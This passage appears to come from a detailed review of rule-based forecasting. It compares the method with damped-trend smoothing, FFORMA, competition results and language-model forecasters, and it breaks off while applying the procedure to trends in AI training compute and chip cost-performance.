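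All 126 series came from a collection that forecasters had studied for a decade. Makridakis, who led the competition, was one of the five experts who supplied many of the rules by thinking aloud, and Armstrong had co-written a commentary on the competition. Collopy and Armstrong acknowledge that they may have learned rules that work only for data like these. Testing on new series from the same collection guards against rules that fit the quirks of a few series, but not against rules that fit a feature of the whole collection. Here 87 percent of the series had a rising long-run trend, so rules that favour rising trends would do well in every batch.

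The authors also coded the features themselves, so the test shows how accurate the rules were when applied by the people who wrote them. For the last batch, they coded independently and agreed on an average of 89 percent of the codings. They agreed only 81 percent of the time on whether the long-run trend had been changing, a feature that can reduce the weight on the fitted line in the long-range model to zero.

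### Which series gained

Collopy and Armstrong had predicted that the rules would help most with steady series whose causes they understood. To check, they sorted all 126 series by their features and took the median cumulative relative absolute error over six years for each group. The results are in their 2001 chapter with Adya.

| Series | Number | Equal weights | Rule-based forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
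| Causal forces known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Causal forces unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Long-run trend significant | 104 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Long-run trend not significant | 22 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Little variation around the trend | 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Much variation around the trend | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| No signs of instability | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| One sign of instability | 39 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
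| Two signs | 48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| More than two signs | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Signs of instability include outliers, sudden jumps in level and a changing long-run trend. On the 19 series with no such signs, the rules had about half the error of the equal-weights average. But 68 of the 126 series had two or more of these signs, and on those the rules did no better than the average. A forecaster can check for these signs before deciding whether the rules are worth the extra work.

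As intended, the rules did little harm on difficult series. On the 22 series without a significant trend, Holt's method alone had an error 50 percent larger than the random walk's, while the rules were slightly more accurate than the random walk.

For series with unknown forces, the rules did worse than the equal-weights average, scoring 0.87 against 0.83 (lower is better). This surprised the developers, because most of the rules don't use the causal-force label and should help even without it. They caution that the group has only 22 series.

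The poor result on the 22 series with unknown causal forces may be due to a lack of clear trends rather than the missing label. The percentages in Armstrong and Collopy's 1993 paper imply that about 12 of these series (55 percent) had a significant long-run trend, compared with about 92 of the 104 series with known forces (88 percent). The rules gain little on series without a clear trend, whatever the label. When Armstrong and Collopy switched the labels off for the 104 series, the rules still beat the equal-weights average by a wide margin in forecasts six years ahead.

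The scores in the table are probably too good overall, because they come from running the final rules on all 126 series, including the 90 used for tuning. The groups also overlap heavily, so the rows don't show how much each feature matters by itself.

Very short series are another weak spot. In an unpublished analysis of the annual sales data collected by Schnaars, the developers found it hard to improve on the rule "if there are fewer than eight observations, use the random walk".

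### Damped-trend smoothing as a rival

In 1999 Gardner asked whether a forecaster needed 99 rules. He compared the published results of rule-based forecasting with those of damped-trend smoothing, a method he had developed with Eddie McKenzie in the 1980s. Gardner recalled in 2015 that when they developed it, he was working on inventory control for the US Navy and worried about overforecasting demand for spare parts, which usually leads to excess stock.

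The method is Holt's exponential smoothing with one extra number, φ, which in Gardner's test lies between 0 and 1. Each year's projected change is φ times the change before it, so the forecast h years ahead is

level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With a trend of 10 and a φ of 0.8, the projected changes are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total rise after six years is 29.5. A φ of 1 gives Holt's straight line, which rises by 60, and a φ of 0 gives a flat forecast. A computer picks the φ and the two smoothing weights that would have forecast the past best. The history of the series therefore determines how far to trust the trend, while in rule-based forecasting this depends partly on the forecaster's judgment.

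Gardner fitted the method to the same 126 series and replaced outliers automatically. He also looked at the plots and removed irrelevant early years from 16 series. This took some judgment, but he needed no causal forces and didn't code the other features. For the 90 test series, the median errors were as follows.

| Batch | One year, damped trend | One year, rules | Six years, damped trend | Six years, rules |
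|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 series) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| 2 (36 series) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 (36 series) | 3.3 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |
| Weighted average | 2.8 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 11.9 |

Rule-based forecasting and the damped trend were about equally accurate one year ahead. Gardner tried eight ways of fitting the damped trend to the full 126 series, and the one-year error ranged from 2.6 to 3.4 percent. The version he had chosen in advance was the best of the eight, so its small lead over the rules is little evidence that the damped trend is more accurate.

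For forecasts six years ahead, the rules' error was on average 20 percent smaller than the damped trend's, but the damped trend did better in the last batch. Gardner could not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant because he did not have Collopy and Armstrong's errors for individual series.

Gardner suggests that the damped trend was less accurate than the rules at long range because the first two batches contained some series that were hard to extrapolate, and he plots eight of them. One is General Motors' sales, which were falling at the end of the historical data. The damped trend therefore projected a further fall, but sales rose steeply. Collopy and Armstrong had learned about a strike and corrected for it. Without this series and one other, the damped trend's six-year error in the first batch drops from 16.9 to 12.3 percent. The rules' error might drop too,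 but Gardner had no way to calculate it.

The explanation doesn't hold for the second batch, where the difference was largest. Leaving out the six problematic series there lowers the damped trend's error only from 16.1 to 15.9 percent, still far above the rules' 9.1 percent. The rules' long-range advantage comes largely from 36 series, and the reasons remain unclear.

The labels may account for much of the system's long-range advantage. Without them, the rules had a six-year error of 14.26 percent on the 104 series with known forces, close to the damped trend's 14.8 percent on the 90 test series. The two samples overlap but differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, most of the other rules together improve long-range forecasts about as much as the damped trend's single fitted damping parameter does.

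Which method does better also depends on the error measure. In the last batch, the rules and the damped trend had almost the same median error over the six years, at 8.7 and 8.9 percent. But the rules had a mean error of 15.0 percent, compared with 13.3 for the damped trend. In the sixth year alone, the means were 23.6 and 19.1. A mean gives more weight to large errors, and the rules evidently had more of them or worse ones. Collopy and Armstrong had found something similar in the same batch, where the mean absolute percentage error was the only measure on which the rules did worse than equal weights. This matters more to a firm that could go bankrupt after one very bad forecast than to a firm that forecasts thousands of products.

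Gardner concluded that neither rule-based forecasting nor the damped trend was consistently more accurate, and that the damped trend was much simpler to use and understand. He suggested adding it to the methods that the rules combine, perhaps in place of Holt's or Brown's smoothing. Collopy and Armstrong agreed in their 2001 chapter that it might be a useful addition. They also cited evidence that averaging works better with at least five methods than with four.

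Adding a fifth forecast to the average would also require retuning the damping rules and the starting weights. The rules already damp the long-range trend, so without retuning they would damp part of it twice.

The disagreement about judgment continued in 2015, when Armstrong and two colleagues published a checklist for cautious forecasting that leaves the amount of damping to the forecaster. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) recommended estimating the amount from the data instead. Such an estimate is more objective, but it can reflect only what has already happened, so it could not have allowed for the end of the General Motors strike.

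### Automatic versions

Vokurka, Flores and Pearce (1996), in *Automatic feature identification and graphical support in rule-based forecasting*, built a system that automatically identifies the features of a series and then chooses a forecasting method, whereas Collopy and Armstrong's rules assign weights to several. The system's options include simple exponential smoothing, damped-trend smoothing, a method that splits a series into trend and other patterns, and an average of all the methods. In a second version, the user looks at the series and chooses the method.

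Gardner compared both versions with damped-trend smoothing on all 126 series.

| Method | One year | Six years | Cumulative, years 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice | 3.4 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| User's choice | 3.6 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Damped trend alone | 2.6 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

The automatic system could have chosen the damped trend every time, so choosing a method for each series made its long-range forecasts worse. Gardner's way of fitting the damped trend explains only part of the difference. When he fitted it by minimising squared errors, as Vokurka and his colleagues had done, its six-year error was still only 15.4 to 15.9 percent.

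Users' forecasts six years ahead had a 15 percent smaller error than the automatic system's. Collopy and Armstrong's 2001 chapter describes the benefit of user intervention as not substantial, which fits the one-year results better than the six-year ones.

Vokurka and his colleagues found no significant difference between their system and Collopy and Armstrong's. On the 90 test series, however, their automatic version had a six-year error of 17.0 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for Collopy and Armstrong's rules. A gap that large matters in practice, but 90 series may be too few to show whether it is real.

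Both systems beat equal weights, but they were compared with different averages, and beating an average is impressive only if the methods in it are good. On the 90 series, the average in Vokurka and his colleagues' study had a one-year error of 6.9 percent, worse than the random walk's 5.8 and about twice the 3.5 percent in the 1992 test. Adya and colleagues also reported an error for equal weights. For the 36 series in the last batch, the three papers give one-year errors of 4.3, 4.9 and 7.1 percent for equal weights, probably because they averaged different methods.

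Collopy and Armstrong's own system also became more automatic. In *Automatic Identification of Time Series Features for Rule-Based Forecasting* (2001), Adya, Collopy and colleagues compared their feature-detecting program with human coders on 122 of the original series. Forecast accuracy was similar for 30 percent of the series. Automatic coding produced more accurate forecasts for half of the rest and less accurate ones for the other half. The program also found features in more series than the human coders had.

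The developers then tried the automatic system on 458 new series and reported results consistent with the original ones. This is useful support because the original data could no longer provide a fresh test. The automatic system had a six-year error of 12.9 percent on the last batch of 36 original series, compared with 14.2 percent for the 1992 rules, but by then the developers had repeatedly used those series to check changes to the system.

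### The M3-Competition

The M3-Competition offered a much larger test. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000), a paper by its organisers, compared the results with those of the two earlier M-Competitions. The 3,003 series consisted of 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series, according to the International Institute of Forecasters, which distributes the data. Each yearly series had at least 14 observations and each monthly series at least 48, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

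Adya and colleagues entered an automatic version of the rules. The organisers had provided little information about the series, and several had no title beyond "Sales", so the team labelled the causal forces of every series as unknown. They used the 64-rule version without Brown's smoothing. They removed seasonal patterns from the shorter-period data before forecasting and restored them afterwards.

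The developers had designed the rules for series with known forces, so they expected accuracy to fall. To compensate, they used a set of series from the competition to retune three rules that apply when the forces are unknown. The rule that damps the long-range trend made the most difference. They raised its damping from 5 percent to 40 percent for annual data and 10 percent for quarterly data, and lowered it to 3 percent for monthly and other data. These settings have similar effects over a year, since a cut of 10 percent each quarter removes 34 percent of the trend and a cut of 3 percent each month removes 31 percent.

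The earlier invented series, which stood at 200 with an R-squared of 0.95 and an unknown label, has a damping factor D of 0.067 under the original rule and 0.417 under the new one. The share of the yearly trend left in year 6 is (1 − D)⁵.

| Share of the long-range trend left | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule (5%) | 100% | 93% | 87% | 81% | 76% | 71% |
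| M3 rule (40%) | 100% | 58% | 34% | 20% | 12% | 7% |

With the M3 rule, the long-range model adds only 2.3 years' worth of trend over six years, compared with 5.1 under the original rule. By the sixth year, its forecast has almost stopped rising.

When the two models are blended as in the 1992 rules, the heavier damping can also make the forecast fall while both models are still rising. For this series, changing only the damping lowers the year 6 forecast from 239 to about 222, slightly below the year 5 forecast of about 223. The forecast falls because the blend keeps moving from the higher, undamped short-range model to the lower long-range one.

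The annual setting changed eightfold, which shows how uncertain the numbers in the rules are. Only 22 of the original 126 series had unknown forces, so Collopy and Armstrong had little evidence for the 5 percent. They had even less for many other rules. In their 2001 chapter, they count 28 features that could describe a series, enough for over a billion combinations, and recommend tuning the rules on many thousands of series. They consider results from fewer than 100 monthly series unreliable.

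The rules needed further changes for quarterly and monthly data. In trials, Holt's method alone consistently beat them over the first five periods, possibly because of the damping for unknown forces. Adya and colleagues found that Holt's lead came from smooth series without sudden jumps. They added a rule that gives Holt's method all the starting weight for the trend when such a series also has recent and long-run trends that agree. The rules did better than Holt's method when the two trends disagreed.

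Collopy and Armstrong report that, in the competition, the rules were substantially more accurate than the random walk and equal-weights combining on annual series. On shorter-period series, the rules did not improve on combining. The developers think poor tuning may be the reason. They discuss the entry in two papers but do not give its error or its rank among the methods. The International Institute of Forecasters has published the forecasts of 24 methods from the competition, which allow a more exact comparison.

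The rules did better than equal weights on annual data, but they were not among the leading methods. The best performers overall were the Theta method, which extrapolates from past data alone, and two commercial programs, ForecastPro and ForecastX. Hyndman lists their average errors as 13.01, 13.19 and 13.49 percent. These are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

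With ordinary percentage errors, ForecastX moves narrowly into first place, at 17.35 compared with 17.42 for Theta. Theta leads again when Hyndman divides the errors by those of a no-change forecast over the historical data. The choice of measure can therefore change the order of methods with similar scores, but it doesn't change the whole ranking. In *The M3 Competition* (2005), Koning, Franses and colleagues found that the measures were significantly related and that some methods were significantly better than others.

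They also found no proof of one of the competition's conclusions, that a combination of methods is more accurate than the individual methods in it. This also matters for the 1992 results, because their main benchmark was the equal-weights average.

The M3 entry could not test the labels, since every series had the same one. But its success on annual data suggests that the other rules, with heavier damping, can beat a simple average without any knowledge of causes. This result agrees with Armstrong and Collopy's earlier test with the labels switched off, and it is much broader evidence than the 22 series on which the rules had shown no advantage.

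The weaker results on quarterly and monthly data are not evidence against the labels either. Collopy and Armstrong argue that studies with so little knowledge of the series underestimate the accuracy of the full method. They may be right, but the competition provides no evidence for this, because nobody knows how good the labels would have been. Many would have been guesses based on titles like "Sales", and in the 1993 test unclear labels did not improve the forecasts.

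A direct test would need only the M3 series with informative descriptions. People who had not seen the outcomes could label these series, and a computer could then run the rules three times, once with those labels, once with every label set to "unknown", and once with every label set to "growth". Armstrong and Collopy did not report the all-growth run in 1993.

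## Rivals that learn the weights or read the context

Collopy and Armstrong tuned their rules on 90 series but thought that tuning needed many thousands. In 2018 the M4-Competition provided 100,000, enough for a computer to work out the weights without an expert's rules. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018) did this in *FFORMA* (feature-based forecast model averaging). Like rule-based forecasting, FFORMA uses the features of a series to weight several forecasts, but it learns the weights from past errors on other series.

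### How FFORMA sets the weights

Montero-Manso (2018) explains in *M4 methodology* that the team first held back the end of each series they had received, so that they could check forecasts against known values.

They then calculated 42 features from the rest of each series. Some resemble features in the 99 rules, such as the strength of the trend and the number of observations. Others are more technical, such as autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value is related to earlier ones. All 42 come from the numbers alone, so none of them is a causal force.

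Next, they ran nine standard methods on each shortened series and measured the forecast errors. The methods include the random walk, automatic exponential smoothing, the Theta method, a small neural network, and ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and past errors.

The team then trained a model to predict good weights from the features. The model consists of decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a series has more than 30 observations. A procedure called gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each reducing the error that remains. The trees give every method a score, and a formula turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

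weight of a method = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all methods

If three methods score 0.7, 0 and 0, the exponentials of their scores are about 2, 1 and 1, so their weights are 50, 25 and 25 percent. For the invented firm in year 8, giving half the weight to Holt's forecast of 156 and a quarter each to the random walk's 146 and the fitted line's 158.6 would produce a combined forecast of about 154.

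To forecast a new series, the computer calculates its features, gets the weights from the trees and averages the nine forecasts.

The training minimises the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, not the error of the combined forecast. Suppose the firm sells 152. The random walk is 6 too low and Holt's method is 4 too high, so with equal weights their average error is 5. But the combined forecast is 151, which is off by only 1. The training does not account for this cancelling, so it favours whichever method is likely to do best alone. Montero-Manso considers such weights less prone to overfitting than unrestricted ones.

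FFORMA needs no coding by hand, but the way it sets weights is much harder to check than the rules in rule-based forecasting. Anyone can read rule 45, which moves 20 points of weight to the random walk when the recent trend is unstable. FFORMA's final model came from 94 rounds of boosting, with trees up to 14 splits deep.

### What the learned weights gained in M4

FFORMA came second in the competition. According to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022), its error was 14 percent smaller than that of a simple average of the nine methods it combines. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the learned weights add, although an average of nine unscreened methods is a fairly easy benchmark.

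The table compares FFORMA with the winner and two simpler methods. The scores are Hyndman's scaled errors, so lower is better. The first three rows come from *FFORMPP* (2019), which tests a related method, and the last comes from *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019).

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (smoothing with a neural network) | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
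| FFORMA | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.44 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Halved trend | 3.05 | 1.17 | 0.97 |

A person could almost calculate the halved trend by hand. Castle and colleagues halve the average past change and extend it from the last value, with a small correction for the latest surprise. They use logarithms for most series. Without the correction or logarithms, the invented firm's average change is 46/6, or about 7.7. Half of that is about 3.8, so the forecasts for the next three years are about 150, 154 and 158.

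On yearly data, the type for which Collopy and Armstrong wrote their rules, the simple halved-trend method matched FFORMA. Both had errors 11 percent smaller than those of automatic exponential smoothing. Castle and colleagues designed the halved trend after the competition, with some benefit of hindsight. Still, a forecaster with a few yearly series would probably do about as well with cautious damping as with learned weights. FFORMA's advantage over the halved trend is clearer on quarterly and monthly data, at 5 and 8 percent respectively.

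Later work changed the features but had less effect on accuracy. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) reviews several successors, including one that extracts features from images of the series. It scored 3.13 on yearly data, slightly worse than FFORMA. How a forecaster uses the predicted errors seems to matter more. In the *FFORMPP* tests, choosing the single method with the lowest predicted error gave a yearly score of 3.37, while taking the median forecast of the best four gave 3.07. Vokurka and his colleagues had also done worse by choosing a method for each series than Gardner did by using the damped trend for all of them.

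Averaging forecasts has held up well in general. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' summary, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the organisers' benchmark, a simple combination. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) still describes simple linear combinations as the accepted state of the art for combining forecasts, though it explores more elaborate ones.

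*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning entry. Exponential smoothing estimates the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately. A neural network trained on many series at once then supplies the trend, which can be curved. The entry's symmetric percentage error was close to 10 percent smaller than the benchmark's.

Smyl also gave the network the only background information available, a tag that placed each series in one of six groups, such as finance or industry. These tags are much coarser than causal forces. Unit sales of a promoted product and of the product it is replacing could both be tagged "industry", although the first would have growth forces and the second decay forces.

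The M4 organisers had removed the names and dates from the series, so nobody could have added better labels. Castle and colleagues note that the removal ruled out any use of subject knowledge. M4 therefore shows how well a computer can weight forecasts when nobody knows what the series measure. The developers of rule-based forecasting faced the same situation in M3.

The missing dates also made it possible for a method to use future information that a company forecasting next year's sales would not have. Some series ended later than others, so a method trained on the whole collection could learn the effects of a recession from one series and apply them to another that ended before the recession began.

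The next competition, M5, used daily sales at Walmart and included prices and calendar events. *Forecasting with trees*, by Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, calls the prevalence of gradient-boosted trees among the top entries perhaps the competition's most eye-catching result. With thousands of related products and recorded prices, a computer can estimate how customers respond to a price cut. A forecaster with one yearly series and a new competitor about to open has no comparable data and still needs judgment.

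### People choosing the model

A forecaster can also look at the plot and choose a method. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, tested this with 693 people, mostly students but including 90 practitioners. Each worked through 32 monthly series from the M3-Competition. The researchers fitted four exponential smoothing models to five years of data and kept a sixth year to score the forecasts. The models had a damped trend, a seasonal pattern, both or neither.

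About half the participants compared the forecasts and chose a model from a list. The others said whether the series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and the software used the matching model. The researchers compared both groups with a standard algorithm that selects a model by how closely it fits past data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

On average, the people who answered the two questions scored higher than those who chose from the list, and about as well as the algorithm. Their scaled error was also lower than the list group's, by 0.05 or about 5 percent. This supports one part of Collopy and Armstrong's design, in which people identify features and rules turn them into weights.

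Both groups avoided the worst model more often than the algorithm did. The algorithm also chose a model with a trend for only 22 percent of the series, although such a model turned out best for 44 percent. People chose one 49 percent of the time when choosing from the list and 54 percent of the time when answering the questions, which was slightly too often but closer to the right share.

The researchers chose the series for the comparison so that the algorithm found the best model for exactly half of them. Across all 1,428 monthly series in M3, it found the best model for only 36 percent, so the sample may have made the algorithm look better than usual.

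Averaging helped again when Petropoulos and colleagues combined the forecast from each person's chosen model with the forecast from the algorithm's. The average had a smaller scaled error than the algorithm alone in 90 percent of cases. Among participants who answered the questions, averaging also narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 0.31 to 0.14. A manager who doesn't know which employee is best at choosing models from plots can therefore average the forecast from any employee's choice with the algorithm's and usually get a more accurate forecast than the algorithm's alone.

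Differences between the people making the choice explained less than 1 percent of the variation in errors, while differences between series explained about 82 percent. Practitioners did significantly better than students on only one measure in one of the two groups.

This may be because the task gave experts little chance to use their expertise. Participants judged what they saw in the plots, and the researchers did not tell them where the data came from. The experiment shows that people can recognise a trend about as well as an algorithm, but it does not show whether they know when the trend will end.

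### A general rule of caution

Armstrong later extended the idea behind the contrary-series rule to forecasting in general. With Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe, he proposed a "Golden Rule of Forecasting", which is to be conservative, meaning that a forecast should be consistent with everything known about the present and the past. In their 2014 draft, they turn the rule into 28 guidelines and report 150 experimental comparisons, with an average error reduction of 28 percent per guideline.

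Four of the guidelines say when to be cautious about a trend.

| Situation | Error reduction | Comparisons that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | 5% | 10 |
| The trend conflicts with the causal forces | 30% | 10 |
| The horizon is longer than the history | 43% | 1 |
| Short-term and long-term trends disagree | Not measured | 0 |

The 30 percent figure is almost certainly the average of the ten comparisons in the 1993 paper (five data sets at two horizons), so it is not new evidence for the labels.

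Only about a fifth of the trends in the economic data were contrary, so the gain across all series would be roughly 6 percent. Damping by statistical rules alone, which requires no labels, gives a similar gain of 5 percent.

Armstrong and his coauthors write that they found no study in which following a guideline harmed accuracy, but their own draft contains an exception. One guideline recommends judgmental bootstrapping, which replaces an expert with a formula fitted to the expert's forecasts. The formula did better than the experts in eight of eleven studies and worse in one, where it applied a mistaken belief about causes more consistently than the experts had. A wrong causal-force label can do the same harm, since a computer will apply it consistently.

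Being conservative does not always mean forecasting less change. The draft gives Moore's Law as an exception to damping. Computer performance had doubled roughly every two years for over half a century, and the authors saw reasons to expect the causes to continue, so a forecast of sharply slower growth would depart from what was known. Damping is also wrong after an abrupt change in the forces, such as the removal of a tariff. The forecaster still has to judge which case applies, which is much the same judgment as choosing a label.

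### Objections from the damped trend and from data

Gardner objected to the checklist because he thought the data should set the amount of damping. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) had already given a reason. In its model, the current trend has a probability φ of surviving each period, and otherwise a new one may replace it. If φ is 0.8, today's trend has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five more periods. The amount of damping then reflects how long trends have tended to last in that series.

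Fitting the damped trend also selects among simpler methods automatically, because some parameter values turn it into Holt's method, a random walk or a straight line. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted it to the 3,003 M3 series, they got the full damped trend for only 43 percent and one of these special cases for the rest. This gives the forecaster some of the flexibility of the 99 rules without any coding.

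The choice of damping is less certain for yearly data than it looks. Gardner and McKenzie's fits had some damping in 71 percent of the yearly series when the starting level and trend were estimated from the first five observations, but in only 57 percent when they were estimated from the whole history. The average error over all the M3 series barely changed, from 13.5 to 13.8 percent. Several amounts of damping evidently fit a short history almost equally well, so outside knowledge could improve the choice.

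In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos raised a different objection. They argued that forecasters should choose methods by the characteristics of the data, because a general preference for caution or simplicity can make forecasts less accurate. They tested several methods on 998 long monthly series from M3. The table divides each method's error by that of a random walk adjusted for the seasons, so a score below 1 means the method was more accurate than that benchmark.

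| Method | All (998) | Seasonal (608) | Non-seasonal (390) | Stable (249) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend, adjusted for seasons | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| ARIMA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| Holt's method | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.52 |

A series is "stable" if the methods' ranking on it stayed much the same over time. Fildes and Petropoulos report that ARIMA did about 35 percent better on stable series than simpler methods such as simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method.

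Most of that gap probably comes from seasonal patterns, which ARIMA can model. The two simpler methods used data that had not been seasonally adjusted. ARIMA's advantage on stable series is only 7 percent over the seasonally adjusted random walk, which is as simple as those two methods. On non-seasonal series, simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend, was the best method in the table. The results therefore support seasonal adjustment but give little reason to be less cautious about trends.

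Choosing by past performance did not help much either. Fildes and Petropoulos picked out the 224 series on which ARIMA had been the most accurate method in a trial period. In the following period, the damped trend did as well on those series as ARIMA, scoring 0.933 against 0.939.

Their other counterexample uses the petrol price to test the advice to shrink the estimated effects of causes towards equality. With 60 months of data, a model that weighted four predictors equally had errors 11 percent larger than those of ordinary regression up to six months ahead, and 23 percent larger from seven to twelve months ahead. The test covers only one price over two years, but it shows that the advice can fail. With only 24 months of data, the two methods were about equally accurate at the shorter horizons, which suggests that equal weights are mainly useful when data are scarce.

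### Models that can read about the series

The damped trend and FFORMA work from numbers alone. So do the basic versions of *pretrained time-series models*, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Developers train such a model once on a very large collection of series, and a forecaster can then apply it to a new series without refitting it. This extends what Smyl did within M4. Like any extrapolation method, a model that receives only the numbers cannot allow for events that have not yet affected them.

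A language model can also take a written description. Williams, Ashok and colleagues built the *Context is Key* benchmark in 2024 to test whether this helps. It has 71 forecasting tasks, each combining a numerical history with text needed for a good forecast. The text may describe a coming event, a limit that the values cannot exceed, or how one variable affects another. The most accurate approach they tested gave a large language model the history and the text and asked for the future values. It beat statistical methods and pretrained time-series models, though the language models made some serious errors.

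The result shows that a language model can use written knowledge, a task that rule-based forecasting leaves to a human coder. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy an ordinary forecaster would gain, because the developers wrote the tasks so that the text would matter. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the direction of a change. A causal-force label gives only the direction, while a sentence saying that a shop will close for two weeks in March also gives the timing and size. If the text improves a forecast, the extra detail may be the reason.

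A cleaner test would keep the history fixed and change only one sentence, which would state that the forces push the series up, that they push it down, or that their direction is unknown. Experts would have to choose the correct version before the outcome was known. Comparing the correct version with the "unknown" one would measure what the direction adds, and the false version would show how much harm a wrong label does. Neither of Collopy and Armstrong's comparisons meets this standard. One of the two futures in their congressional mail example was imaginary, and Collopy and Armstrong chose the labels for the on-off test decades after the events.

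Hindsight is an even greater problem with language models. A model's training text may include the recovery of General Motors' sales after the 1970 strike, so the model could forecast the recovery without any understanding of strikes. The M3 and M4 outcomes are also public, so a pretrained model may have been trained on them. Removing names and dates makes the outcome harder to recall, but also removes the subject knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

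The safest remedy is to forecast values that did not exist when the model's training ended. *Context is Key* favours recent data and alters some of the older series, which makes memorised answers less likely but does not rule them out. This protection also weakens over time, because later models train on later data. A forecaster comparing a language model with hand-chosen labels can avoid the problem by recording both sets of forecasts now and scoring them as the actual figures arrive.

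Until such results exist, a forecaster can use both the labels and the newer methods. The forecaster can produce a forecast with a damped trend or FFORMA, check its direction against a clear label, and move it towards no change if the two conflict.

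## Applying the procedure to AI computing power and spending

The computing power and money that companies put into AI have grown much faster than the sales figures and economic totals behind the 99 rules. The choice of label therefore matters more, because when growth is this fast, a small difference in damping compounds into a very large difference in the forecast. Collopy and Armstrong's procedure is to delete irrelevant early data, choose the functional form, label the forces and damp the trend. The labels, start dates and horizons below are a new application of that procedure, and nobody appears to have published a test of causal-force labels on AI data.

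Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. All four series are multiplicative. Anyone who labels them today already knows which way they went, so the labels are not independent of the trends. The case against each label therefore deserves as much attention as the case for it.

### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI finds a similar rate, 4.4-fold a year, for AI models since 2010.

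The case for a growth label is that more computing power has consistently produced better models, which bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since each company passed $1 billion in revenue, OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, though Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold after July 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

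The case against extrapolating the trend is mainly that growth may slow. Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs, but there is little room left to lengthen the runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading models would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and everything else continued, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4).

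Chip supply also limits the growth of training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the supply doubles every year. A run that takes 1 percent of the supply today would exceed the whole supply in seven years. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the leading laboratories, whose computing power has so far grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it.

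Developers might also decide that bigger runs are not worth the money. The largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Grok 4 still held the record in 2026, which could mean that growth has slowed, or only that companies no longer disclose their largest runs.

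Regulation has so far been a weaker force. The European Union's AI Act regulates models more closely if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI keeps a list of models above that threshold. Training Grok 4 took fifty times that many operations, so the Act has evidently not stopped the largest developers from training larger models.

None of these arguments is a reason to expect the largest runs to shrink, so "growth" is a reasonable label. However, the fivefold rate is much less certain than the growth itself.

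### Computing performance per dollar

The average performance that buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Chip designers have strong reasons to keep improving their products, and the long-run record supports a growth label for computing power per dollar. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, cost about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but was roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore provided about 37 times as much computing power per dollar, an increase of 49 percent a year over nine years.

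Shortages could work against the label, because a seller with more orders than chips can raise its prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, supply was tight in 2025 because of bottlenecks in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process of joining the parts of a chip together. But the series would fall only if prices rose faster than performance, and they rose far more slowly over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300.

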